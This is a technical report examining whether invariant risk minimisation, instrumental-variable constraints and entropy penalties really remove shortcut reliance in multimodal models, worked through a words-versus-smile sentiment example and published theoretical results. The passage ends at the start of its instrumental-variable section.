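# Causal, instrumental-variable and entropy penalties for debiasing multimodal models: do they remove reliance on shortcuts?

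## Shortcuts in multimodal models and what it means to remove them

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that makes each prediction from several kinds of data, such as an image and text, or a speaker's words, voice and face. In visual question answering, the model answers a written question about a photograph. In multimodal sentiment analysis, it estimates whether a speaker's attitude is positive or negative from a short clip of them talking. Models for both tasks learn from labelled examples. These examples usually contain shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

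Researchers have borrowed several tools from causal inference and information theory to stop models from relying on shortcuts. Most are penalties, which are extra terms added to the loss that training minimises. It is often hard to tell whether a penalty has ended the reliance or only raised a score, partly because people use "removing a shortcut" to mean different things.

### Two shortcuts

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) points out that in the best-known dataset for visual question answering, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", so a model can score well on them from the opening words alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) credits Goyal and colleagues with discovering in 2017 that models often answered correctly without the image. Far stronger models can still do this. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), Google's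 Gemini-3.1-Pro answers 58.2%, 61.1% and 63.4% of the questions in three video benchmarks without the video. Some of these answers come from general knowledge rather than quirks of the data, but an ordinary benchmark score does not separate the two.

The other shortcut, a smile, appears in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (Mai and Han, 2026), which shows a clip of a speaker smiling while making a negative comment. A conventionally trained model gets the sentiment wrong. Mai and Han argue that this happens because models can over-rely on smiles in the training data at the expense of what people say.

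Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task, so someone has to decide which cues should matter for each one. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2022) treats a smiling face as useful evidence, because it helps a model focus on the word "great", and treats the word "movie" as the misleading cue. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) describes a clip in which a smile is misleading because it masks the anger in the speaker's words and tone. Models built on large language models often make the opposite mistake and rely too much on words. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 clips whose words are misleading, for instance because of sarcasm or polite refusal. The best model tested without task-specific training got 32.7% of them right.

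### Terms

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which adjusts the model to minimise its average loss on the pooled training data. ERM does not distinguish cues that will stay predictive on new data from those that won't.

An environment is a part of the data, such as one source or one recording site, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé et al., 2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, where the task is the same but the vocabulary and local biases differ. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test measures a model on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou et al., 2019) states the goal as finding the predictor $f$ that minimizes the worst-case loss $\max_e R^e(f)$, where $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss in environment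 $e$ and the maximum is over all possible environments, including unsampled ones.

A confounder is a common cause of the input features and the label, which makes them correlate without one causing the other. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats speaker identity, topic and background colour as confounders in sentiment clips, along with frequent words such as "Also", which correlates with positive labels in one dataset. The standard remedy, backdoor adjustment, averages predictions over the confounder's values, weighted by their overall frequencies. *Mitigating input-causing confounding in multimodal learning via the backdoor adjustment* (Makino, Geras and Cho) applies this remedy by modelling a confounder that cannot be observed directly.

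Shortcuts also arise without a confounder. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish two other mechanisms: the label can cause the cue, and the selection of examples can create a correlation between things that are unrelated outside the dataset. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates selection with a dataset of films that have at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score in the dataset.

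Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A two-way prediction has an entropy of 1 bit when it is split 50/50 and 0 bits when it is certain. The mutual information between two variables is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other, on average. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

### The words and the smile

Suppose half the clips have a positive label and half have a negative one. The words agree with the label on 75% of clips in every environment. The smile (present for positive, absent for negative) agrees with the label on 90% of clips in one training environment, 80% in another of equal size, and 10% in the test environment. Given the label, words and smile are independent.

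Over the pooled training data, the smile agrees with the label 85% of the time. A rule has to choose between the smile and the words only when they conflict. The smile is right and the words wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, and the reverse is true with probability 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. The smile is therefore right in about 65% of conflicts, so the most accurate rule on the pooled data always follows the smile. The words affect only the rule's confidence, which is 94% when the cues agree and 65% when they conflict. This rule is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test, while a rule that uses only the words is 75% accurate in both.

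The smile also has higher mutual information with the label than the words do. In training, the smile carries about 0.39 bits about the label and the words carry 0.19. In the test, the smile's figure rises to 0.53 bits, because the smile is wrong nine times in ten and reversing it would give the right label just as often. The ERM model cannot learn this reversal from its training data.

These numbers come from Colored MNIST, a benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape corresponds to the words and its colour to the smile. Their ERM network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in testing, close to the calculation above. A network can exceed 85% on its own training images by memorising some of them. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same agreement rates for colour, with 5,000 images per training environment,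 and reports a test score of 27.2% for ERM, with wide variation between runs.

### What "removed" can mean

Removing a shortcut can mean stable accuracy, where the model is as accurate after the correlation between smile and label shifts as it was before. It can also mean zero reliance, where the model's predictions stay the same when only the smile changes. Veitch and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance and write it as $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$, where $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been had the cue taken the value $z$, with all else fixed. Finally, removal can mean erasure, where nobody can recover the smile from the model's internal representation of the clip.

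The three meanings are related. In the example, a model whose answers depend only on the words has zero reliance and must also have stable accuracy, since the words predict the label equally well everywhere. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) shows why this holds more generally. If predictions are independent of the cue once the label is fixed, accuracy depends only on how predictions relate to labels and on how common each label is, so the cue's correlation with the label doesn't affect it. But after small changes to the model or the setting, a model can satisfy one meaning without satisfying the others.

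A model can have stable accuracy across environments and still rely on a shortcut. For example, a model might follow the words whenever the speaker smiles but reverse the answer they indicate in one of every five clips without a smile. It would be right on 75% of the smiling clips and 65% of the others. If half the clips in every environment contain a smile, the model would score 70% in both training and test. Yet adding or deleting a smile would change a fifth of its answers, so information about the smile must be present somewhere in the network.

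Real models show a milder version of this gap. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that image classifiers that rely on the background have usually learned the relevant features too, and that retraining only the final layer greatly raises accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that group DRO, a specialised training method, owed most of its advantage to better weighting in the final layer and improved the underlying representation little. Neither result involves erasing features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) concluded from medical data that retrained models remain susceptible to the shortcut even though accuracy on the worst group can improve.

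A model can also show zero reliance on a shortcut while still losing accuracy under a shift and encoding the shortcut. Suppose a polite manner produces a smile and a bright tone of voice, always together, and the model predicts from the tone. Editing the smile out of the video changes no answers, but accuracy still falls from 85% to 10% under the shift, and the smile can be recovered from the model's representation of the tone. The edit was too narrow, which is especially likely with multimodal data because one underlying fact can affect several channels. Even a model that uses only genuine evidence may lose accuracy for other reasons. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) shows that a predictor restricted to the observed causes of a label can fail under a shift when other causes are unobserved. For example, if sarcasm that no feature captures cut the agreement between words and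 label to 60% at a new site, a words-only model's accuracy would also drop to 60%.

A slightly contrived example shows how a model can still rely on a cue that has been erased from part of its network. Suppose one part stores what the words suggest and another stores whether the words and smile agree. In the pooled training data, they agree on 67.5% of the clips with a smile and 67.5% of the clips without one, so no method can read the smile from the agreement part. But a final layer that sees both parts can work out the smile exactly and follow it. This matters for methods that split a representation into branches, because checking that a cue is gone from one branch doesn't rule out the model recovering it with the help of another.

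| Model in the example | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Answers that change with the smile alone | Smile readable inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the smile (ERM) | 85% | 10% | All | Yes |
| Follows the words, stores the smile unused | 75% | 75% | None | Yes |
| Follows the words, less reliably without a smile | 70% | 70% | One in five | Yes |
| Follows a tone of voice that accompanies the smile | 85% | 10% | None | Yes |
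| Combines the words with a code for agreement | 85% | 10% | All | Not from the agreement part |

The most important row in practice is probably the model that stores the smile but doesn't use it. Researchers look for stored information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that later layers may never use what a probe finds, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that deleted the information and found that probe accuracy need not match the information's importance to the task. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions in an image model that counts objects. In its final layers, probes read the count from activations at the object positions with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with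 ones from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although probes recovered the count poorly.

Full erasure may not be desirable. In the example, words and smile both track the label, so a probe given only the words can predict the smile correctly 67.5% of the time. Making the smile unpredictable from the representation would therefore mean losing information about the words. A weaker requirement is that the representation contain no information about the smile beyond what the label implies. Veitch and colleagues prove that a model with zero reliance satisfies either full independence or this weaker form, depending on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label, and on how the spurious association arose. However, a model can satisfy the right form and still react to the cue. On one set of product reviews,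 penalising the wrong form of dependence made their model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

### The penalties and the evidence about them

Three families of penalty target shortcuts of this kind. Invariance penalties (the best known is invariant risk minimisation) penalise a representation whose relation to the label differs between environments, as the smile's does (90% against 80%) and the words' does not. Instrumental-variable constraints pull the features used for prediction towards an "instrument", a variable that should affect the input but be independent of the confounder. In multimodal work, the network usually computes this instrument from the input itself. Entropy penalties act on how spread out the predictions are, or how sensitive they are to one modality, for instance by pushing a branch that should hold only shortcuts towards uninformative predictions. Some systems combine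 these approaches. *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMIB, which uses both a learned instrument and an entropy term, for sentiment, humour and sarcasm.

Mathematical arguments can establish stable accuracy or zero reliance, but only for data that meet their assumptions. Experiments with planted shortcuts can provide evidence about all three meanings of removal, because the experimenter can change the cue's correlation with the label, swap the cue in individual examples and probe the model for it. It is still unknown whether natural shortcuts behave like planted ones.

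Benchmarks with shifted data test only for stable accuracy, and only when they also report accuracy on the original distribution. A rule that always contradicts the smile would score 90% in the worked test and 15% in training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* describes a similar case, in which random guesses drawn from the inverse of the training frequencies scored 83% on the yes/no questions of a popular out-of-distribution benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that reversing the answers of a text-only model, which has no access to face or voice, gives the right answer for 94.4% of their 620 misleading clips and 0.7% of the clips whose words point to the right answer.

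In trained models, probes test whether a cue has been erased, while input edits and activation transplants test whether the model relies on it. Where edits take too much work, *UNMASK* (2026) offers an easier screen for text classifiers. It checks whether the model gives the cue's label more often on examples where the cue is present but contradicts the true label than on examples without the cue. Cues that pass this screen are then tested with counterfactual texts. With large pretrained models, researchers usually add or withhold a whole modality, which gives even coarser evidence. When Wang and colleagues added the transcript to muted video, the accuracy of three vision-language models on the misleading clips fell by 46 to 53 points. This is strong evidence that the models relied on the words, but it does not identify which feature of the words was responsible.

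## Invariance penalties: the objective and what has been proved about it

In the words-and-smile example, an invariance penalty should push a model towards the words, because only the smile's agreement with the label differs between the training environments (90% and 80%). Whether it does depends on the form of the penalty, the number of environments, and what varies between them.

### The objective and its practical form

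Arjovsky and colleagues split a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Here $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$, $w\circ\Phi$ is the classifier $w$ applied to the features $\Phi$, and $\bar w$ ranges over all possible classifiers. The constraint requires the same $w$ to be the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each environment separately. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint means solving another minimisation for every environment.

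For squared loss and cross-entropy, the constraint means that any feature value occurring in two environments must have the same average label in both. Suppose the labels are coded as +1 and −1. Among smiling clips, the average label is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, so a representation that holds only the smile violates the constraint. Among clips with positive words, the average is 0.5 in both, so a representation that holds only the words satisfies it. A representation that discards everything also satisfies it, but predicts badly, so the loss term rules it out.

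The two-level problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical form, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Now $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself and $w$ is a single number fixed at 1. Here $\nabla$ is the derivative of the loss in environment $e$ with respect to $w$, taken at $w = 1$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight of the penalty. If scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty is positive.

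A more obvious penalty would be the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected it because it jumps at the representation they wanted, which gives the shortcut zero weight. As that weight shrinks towards zero, the best classifier scales the shortcut back up, so the distance grows, then drops suddenly when the weight reaches zero. The derivative has no such jump. They also proved that, for linear models with convex losses, a single fixed number is enough as the classifier. In that setting, a linear predictor can come from a representation with one classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if this derivative is zero in every environment.

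### The penalty on the words and the smile

Suppose a predictor outputs $c$ times one cue, coded as +1 or −1. Let $a$ be the average product of cue and label in an environment. For the smile, $a$ is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, and for the words it is 0.5 in both. With squared loss, the risk is $1-2ac+c^2$, and its derivative with respect to a multiplier on the output, evaluated at 1, is $2c(c-a)$.

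The predictor that outputs 0.7 times the smile has risks of 0.37 and 0.65 in the two environments and derivatives of −0.14 and +0.14, so it is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second. The predictor that outputs 0.5 times the words has a risk of 0.75 and a derivative of zero in both environments.

| Predictor | Risk, summed over environments | Penalty, summed over environments |
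|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × smile | 1.02 | 0.0392 |
| 0.5 × words | 1.50 | 0 |
| Best use of both cues (ERM) | 0.87 | 0.0144 |
| Always 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Of the first two predictors, the one that uses the smile has the lower objective until $\lambda$ passes 0.48/0.0392, or about 12. A real model can also mix the cues. If $\Phi$ can be any function of words and smile, the best predictor starts to follow the words when the cues conflict at a $\lambda$ of about 20. From then on its accuracy is 75% in every environment, which meets the standard of stable accuracy, but its confidence still depends on the smile. At a $\lambda$ of about 20, a clip with positive words gets a score of 0.89 with a smile and about 0 without one. At a $\lambda$ of 1,000, the scores are 0.58 and 0.48.

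In the limit of infinite penalty weight, the predictor does not use the smile. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied an example with these same numbers and found that IRMv1's limit is 0.5 times the words, which is also the solution to the full two-level objective.

Some other penalties can remove a shortcut at a finite weight. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, worked out which ones, for a model in which a feature's weight $\beta$ is the product of two parameters, as in a two-layer network. After training, that weight has size

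$$|\beta^\star|=\frac{\big[\,|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\,\big]_+}{m+\lambda_4\gamma},$$

where $a$ is the feature's average product with the label, $\mu$ is the strength of ordinary weight decay, $m$ is the curvature of the loss, $\gamma$ measures how much the feature's behaviour differs between environments, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A penalty that acts on one of the two parameters enters through $\lambda_2$ and can bring the numerator to zero. A penalty that acts on their product enters through $\lambda_4$ and only makes the denominator larger.

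For the smile, suppose $a=0.7$, $\mu=0.1$, $m=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$. At a weight of 480, the first kind of penalty eliminates it, while the second kind leaves about 0.10. The words have $\gamma=0$, so neither kind affects them. When the lasting cue also varies somewhat, only a limited range of weights removes the shortcut and keeps the cue, and that range exists only if the shortcut has the lower threshold. Wang and colleagues classify penalties that match average features across environments as eliminating, and Fishr, a gradient-based penalty, as shrinking. They also point out that a finite set of training environments doesn't determine $\gamma$ uniquely without further assumptions.

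### When IRM recovers the invariant predictor

The main positive result of Arjovsky and colleagues is for linear models. It assumes that the label equals a fixed linear function of hidden causal variables, plus zero-mean noise that is independent of them. It also assumes that the observed input is a linear mixture of these and other variables, from which a linear map can recover the causal ones. The other variables may correlate with the noise in any way, which is why a model might use them as shortcuts.

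There must also be enough environments, and they must differ enough from each other. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation keeps $r$ independent directions, the theorem requires more than $d-r+d/r$ environments in "linear general position", meaning that each one rules out some candidate solutions that the others allow. Two random halves of one dataset would not meet this condition. Under these conditions, a representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.

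The theorem requires many environments for realistic inputs. With 768-dimensional text features, a common size in sentiment models, and a representation that keeps 100 directions, it requires 676. Arjovsky and colleagues called the theorem pessimistic because two environments sufficed in some of their experiments. They tried to formulate a similar condition for nonlinear models but could not prove that it usually holds.

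The theorem does not cover the words-and-smile example, because randomly flipping a cue is not the same as adding independent noise. Kamath and colleagues filled part of this gap by showing that, in two-cue problems of this kind, any two distinct environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family. More generally, almost any two environments suffice for the full IRM constraint when inputs and labels take finitely many values and the environments depend analytically (very smoothly) on some underlying parameter. Continuous dependence is not enough, because the relation between cue and label can then follow a different pattern outside the range seen in training.

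Finding all the invariances doesn't guarantee the best predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed a family of environments with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by environment. If every training environment has a negative $\theta$, IRM selects the second, which does worse than the first wherever $\theta$ is positive.

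### Too few environments, and predictors that look invariant

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski asked what IRM does when there are few training environments. In their model, the label shifts the average of the invariant features by the same amount in every environment, and the average of $d_e$ environmental features by amounts that differ between environments. All features have Gaussian noise, and the training data are unlimited, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

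For linear models, whether IRM removes reliance on shortcuts depends on the number of environments. With more than $d_e$ environments, every non-trivial solution that meets the IRM constraint uses only invariant features, except in degenerate cases. If there are $d_e$ or fewer and the environmental shifts are linearly independent, some solution that uses environmental features meets the constraint exactly and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so minimizing the IRM objective gives a solution that relies on shortcuts.

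For example, suppose the shortcuts are the smile and bright lighting, both with unit noise. A positive label raises the smile feature by 2 units and the lighting feature by 1 at one recording site, and by 1 and 2 at another. Their sum rises by 3 at both sites, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal at both. At a new site where a positive label lowers the smile feature by 2 and raises the lighting feature by 1, the sum falls by 1 and so indicates the wrong label. Each environment adds one equation that a combination like this must satisfy, and each environmental feature adds one unknown, so a solution exists until the equations outnumber the unknowns.

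Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, below the threshold, a predictor can meet the constraint using only shortcuts (the environmental features). This predictor makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every training environment where those features are informative enough.

Their result for nonlinear models uses a different construction. Around the typical environmental features of each training environment, draw a ball large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. Inside the balls, the representation drops the environmental features. Outside, it keeps everything. On the training data this predictor is almost identical to the invariant one, and its penalty is tiny because so few examples fall outside. The fraction outside is at most

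$$p_\epsilon=\exp\{-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\},$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon=2$, that is about 4 examples in a million. A test environment whose typical features are far from all the training ones puts nearly all of its examples outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

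The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which allow a representation to memorise them. They cite a related argument that IRM can improve on ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. The theorem is still a serious problem for treating a small penalty as evidence that a network has stopped relying on a shortcut, because the penalty is computed on the training environments and the reliance appears in other environments.

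### Extra solutions that IRMv1 allows

The failures described so far also affect the full IRM objective. Kamath and colleagues found another failure, caused by simplifying IRM to IRMv1, that occurs with two cues even with unlimited data and as many environments as one likes.

In a modified example, the words are right on 90% of clips in every environment, while the smile is right on 80% in one training environment and 75% in the other, so the words are always the better cue. Since the problem is symmetric between positive and negative, two numbers describe a predictor: its score for positive words with a smile and its score for positive words without one. IRMv1's condition gives one quadratic equation in these two numbers per environment. The two equations here have four solutions, the most possible. One solution always outputs zero and one uses the words alone. The other two use both cues,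 and they satisfy the equations for every possible agreement rate of the smile, so adding environments with other rates cannot eliminate them. Solving the equations for other values shows that these two unwanted solutions exist only when the words are right more than about 85% of the time, which is why they did not appear in the original example.

In the limit, IRMv1 selects the solution with the lowest training loss, which is one of the unwanted ones. The losses below are half the squared error in a test environment where the smile predicts the correct label 10% of the time.

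| Predictor | Score, positive words and smile | Score, positive words, no smile | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, infinite weight | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Adding or removing a smile changes the IRMv1 score by 0.66 and the ERM score by 0.49, so the penalty has increased reliance on the shortcut. Accuracy would not reveal this, because ERM, IRM and IRMv1 all follow the words whenever the words and the smile conflict, and all reach 90% accuracy in the test. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on an image version of the problem, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

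Sampling noise can also make IRMv1 fail. When the words are right exactly 75% of the time in each of three environments, IRMv1 approaches the words-only predictor as the penalty weight grows. When Kamath and colleagues changed these rates to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, and made similarly small changes to the smile's rates, the limit became the predictor that always outputs zero. No useful predictor is exactly invariant in data with sampling noise, so a very large penalty weight removes the words as well as the smile. The researchers suggest that raising the weight gradually as the sample grows might avoid this, but note that nobody has a principled way to choose the weight.

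### Representations that encode the environment

The IRM constraint compares average labels only for feature values that occur in more than one environment, so a representation can satisfy it by giving each environment its own feature values. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that the objective favors such a representation when the environment predicts the label.

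Suppose 90% of clips from one site are positive and 90% from another are negative, perhaps because one recorded thank-you messages and the other complaints. A network that recognises the site from the background could output +0.8 for the first and −0.8 for the second. With squared loss, its summed risk is 0.72 and its IRMv1 penalty is zero. A network that outputs 0.5 times the word feature also has zero penalty, but its summed risk is 1.50. The background network therefore has the lower objective at every penalty weight, even though the background cue is useless at a new site.

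Guo and colleagues tested this with a version of Colored MNIST in which colour, label and environment are all strongly correlated. In the mildest of the three settings where they compared methods, IRM's test accuracy was 58.0%, against 30.2% for ERM and 73.1% for a model that saw no colour. In the hardest setting, IRM's accuracy fell to 49.3%. They then added conditional distribution matching to IRM, which makes the features of examples with the same label have similar distributions across environments. A representation that encodes the environment does not meet this condition. The better of two versions raised accuracy from 58.0% to 70.2% in the mildest setting but made no difference in the hardest one. Matching without the IRM penalty scored 23% to 30%.

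The dataset is an imperfect test of the full IRM objective because digit shape is not invariant there either. If a shape never implied more than a 75% chance of a positive label, no environment could have 90% positive labels. The experiment is still relevant to the practical method, because the IRMv1 penalty is zero for a shape-only predictor when shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both training environments, as it does here.

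### Learning invariance without environment labels

All of these results assume that someone has divided the data into environments. Multimodal datasets often come as a single pool, and Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no algorithm can identify the invariant cues from the pool alone. Their counterexample compares two worlds. The first has the same numbers as the earlier example of the words and the smile. In the second, the smile is right 85% of the time in every environment, while the words are right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. When each world's environments are pooled in equal parts, the two worlds produce identical data. Both cues are right on 63.75% of clips, only the smile on 21.25%, only the words on 11.25%, and neither on 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the pool must learn the same thing in both worlds, so it fails in at least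 one. Lin and colleagues also prove that, for any pooled distribution that contains a spurious feature, some other data-generating process gives the same distribution with different invariant features.

Methods that infer environments from the pool therefore depend on a guess about what shortcuts look like. EIIL, for example, trains an ordinary model first and splits the data according to its errors, which works if that model relied on the shortcut. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, EIIL scored 67.2% on the Colored MNIST test, where colour is the shortcut, and 17.8% on a reversed dataset, where shape is the shortcut. IRM with true environment labels scored 66.4% on the first and 84.7% on the second.

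ZIN, their own method, requires additional information about each example, such as when or where it was recorded. A function $\rho$ of this information assigns each example softly to $K$ environments. The penalty for each environment is how much lower the loss there would be with a classifier trained for that environment than with the shared one. Training maximizes the total penalty over $\rho$ and the environment-specific classifiers, and minimizes the overall objective over the representation and the shared classifier. Lin and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this to identify the invariant features. The additional information must separate groups of examples in which the shortcut relates differently to the label, so a recording date helps only if that relationship changed over time.

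### CmIR, a multimodal method

CmIR, the method that Mai and Han propose for sentiment, humour and sarcasm, also works without environment labels. For each modality (language, sound and vision), an encoder splits the features $X_m$ into an invariant part $Z_m^{\text{inv}}$ and a spurious part $Z_m^{\text{spu}}$. Only the invariant parts go to the predictor. The training loss adds three weighted terms per modality to the ordinary prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$:

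$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\sum_m\big(\lambda_1 V_m+\lambda_2 D_m+\lambda_3 Q_m\big).$$

The invariance term $V_m$ needs environments, and Mai and Han create virtual ones by adding Gaussian noise to the features:

$$\tilde X_m^{(e)}=X_m+\alpha^{(e)}\epsilon_m,\qquad \alpha^{(e)}=e\,\alpha^{(1)},\quad e=1,\dots,K.$$

The term sums the absolute differences between the invariant parts computed from the clean clip and from its $K$ noisy copies. Mai and Han also tried comparing the predicted labels across copies, which is closer to IRM, and got similar results. The number of copies varies by dataset, and there is only one for the standard version of the CMU-MOSI sentiment dataset.

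The disentangling term $D_m$ stands in for the mutual information between the invariant and spurious vectors, which is hard to compute. It pushes the two vectors towards being perpendicular, both within a clip and between clips. Mai and Han acknowledge that this is an approximation. It is a loose one, because the term can be zero even when each vector fully encodes the smile, as long as they do so along perpendicular directions. The reconstruction term $Q_m$ is the squared error when a decoder rebuilds $X_m$ from both vectors. It prevents the encoder from discarding information altogether.

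Mai and Han support the method with three theorems. The first defines an invariant representation as one that minimises the largest difference between any two environments in the label's distribution given the representation. From this they conclude that the difference is zero and that the representation holds only causal features. But the minimum can be greater than zero, and a feature with zero difference need not be causal, as the sum of smile and lighting showed.

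The extraction theorem covers the whole loss. It assumes that the label is independent of the environment, that the networks are flexible enough, that only the invariant parts influence the label, and that all three weights go to infinity. Under these assumptions, reconstruction becomes perfect, the invariant part becomes independent of the environment, and the spurious part adds nothing about the label once the invariant part is known. The last step of the proof also needs environments "rich enough" for predictors to be distinguished, but the theorem's statement doesn't include this condition.

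A bigger difficulty is that Mai and Han assume the label is independent of the spurious part, which excludes the shortcuts that matter most. The smile is a shortcut because it is not independent of the label, and in the example it carries information that the words lack. The correct split puts the words in one part and the smile in the other. Because both cues track the label, the two parts have 0.09 bits of mutual information, so an infinite weight on mutual information would rule out this split.

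According to the risk theorem, a predictor using invariant representations has a strictly lower worst-case loss than one using raw features. The stated assumptions are that the label's distribution given the representation is the same in all environments, that the representation shares more than a minimum amount of information with the input, and that the loss is bounded and changes smoothly. The proof also requires the raw predictor's loss to vary between test environments by more than a certain amount. Mai and Han argue that this usually holds in practice, but they don't list it among the theorem's assumptions. Without it the theorem cannot be true in general, since a raw predictor could compute the invariant representation internally and do equally well. The proof also requires the invariant predictor's loss to be constant across environments, which the example with losses of 0.47 and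 $0.47+0.09\theta$ contradicts.

### Can added noise stand in for environments?

This analysis is original to this report, not taken from Mai and Han's paper. An invariance penalty needs environments in which the smile's relation to the label changes while the words' relation stays the same. Adding noise does not create such environments, because every noisy copy of a clip keeps the clip's label and smile. The smile therefore agrees with the label on 85% of clips in each virtual environment. The noise changes only how easy the smile and the words are to read.

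For example, suppose one feature stores the smile as +1 or −1, another stores the words in the same way, and the noise has standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, as in Mai and Han's settings for the shifted version of CMU-MOSI. The best linear coefficient for predicting the label from the smile falls from 0.70 on clean clips to 0.60 on the noisiest, and the coefficient for the words falls from 0.50 to 0.43. Their ratio stays at 7 to 5 at every noise level. In the real training environments, the smile's coefficient was 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, while the words' coefficient stayed at 0.5.

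Applying IRMv1 to these virtual environments would not help either. Noise makes any linear predictor's scores more variable without making them match the label better, so the only linear predictor with zero penalty is the one that always outputs zero. Strengthening the penalty would therefore suppress the model's use of the words as well as the smile.

A nonlinear encoder can avoid almost all of the penalty. An encoder that outputs only whether the smile feature is positive would change its output on 0.6% of clips at the strongest noise level. Its output would agree with the label on 85% of clean clips and 84.6% of the noisiest, compared with 75% and 74.7% for the words. Both cues pass the invariance test, and using the smile gives a lower prediction loss.

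CmIR's invariance term penalises sensitivity to small changes in the features, and it does not use the labels. It will suppress cues that are faint relative to the noise. If the smile's feature had values of ±0.3 instead of ±1, the strongest noise would cut its coefficient by 64% and that of the words by 14%. This could reduce reliance on a faint shortcut, but it would favour a vivid one. The theorem of Lin and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because the noise is independent of the data and so adds no information about which of their two worlds produced the pool. Any success must come from the built-in assumption that lasting cues are the ones that survive noise.

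One of Mai and Han's tests suggests that simulated environments are not the main source of CmIR's performance. On the shifted version of CMU-MOSI, two-way accuracy stayed between 82.8% and 84.6% as they varied the base noise level $\alpha^{(1)}$ from $10^{-7}$ to 1. At the lower end, the noisy copies are nearly identical to the original clips, so they can hardly represent different recording conditions. Mai and Han acknowledge that feature noise may not capture the complexity of real shifts and suggest using data from several real environments. Grouping clips by speaker, channel or recording date could provide these environments, provided that the smile's relation to the label differs between the groups.

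## Instrumental-variable constraints: can an instrument be learned from the input?

Whereas invariance penalties depend on environments in which the shortcut behaves differently, instrumental variables depend on a source of variation in the input that is unrelated to the confounder. Economists have used instrumental variables since 1928 to estimate effects when they cannot run an experiment. In several recent multimodal methods, a network computes the instrument from the same input it is supposed to correct. This avoids having to find an instrument, but it is doubtful that the computed variable qualifies as one.

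### Three conditions and a worked example

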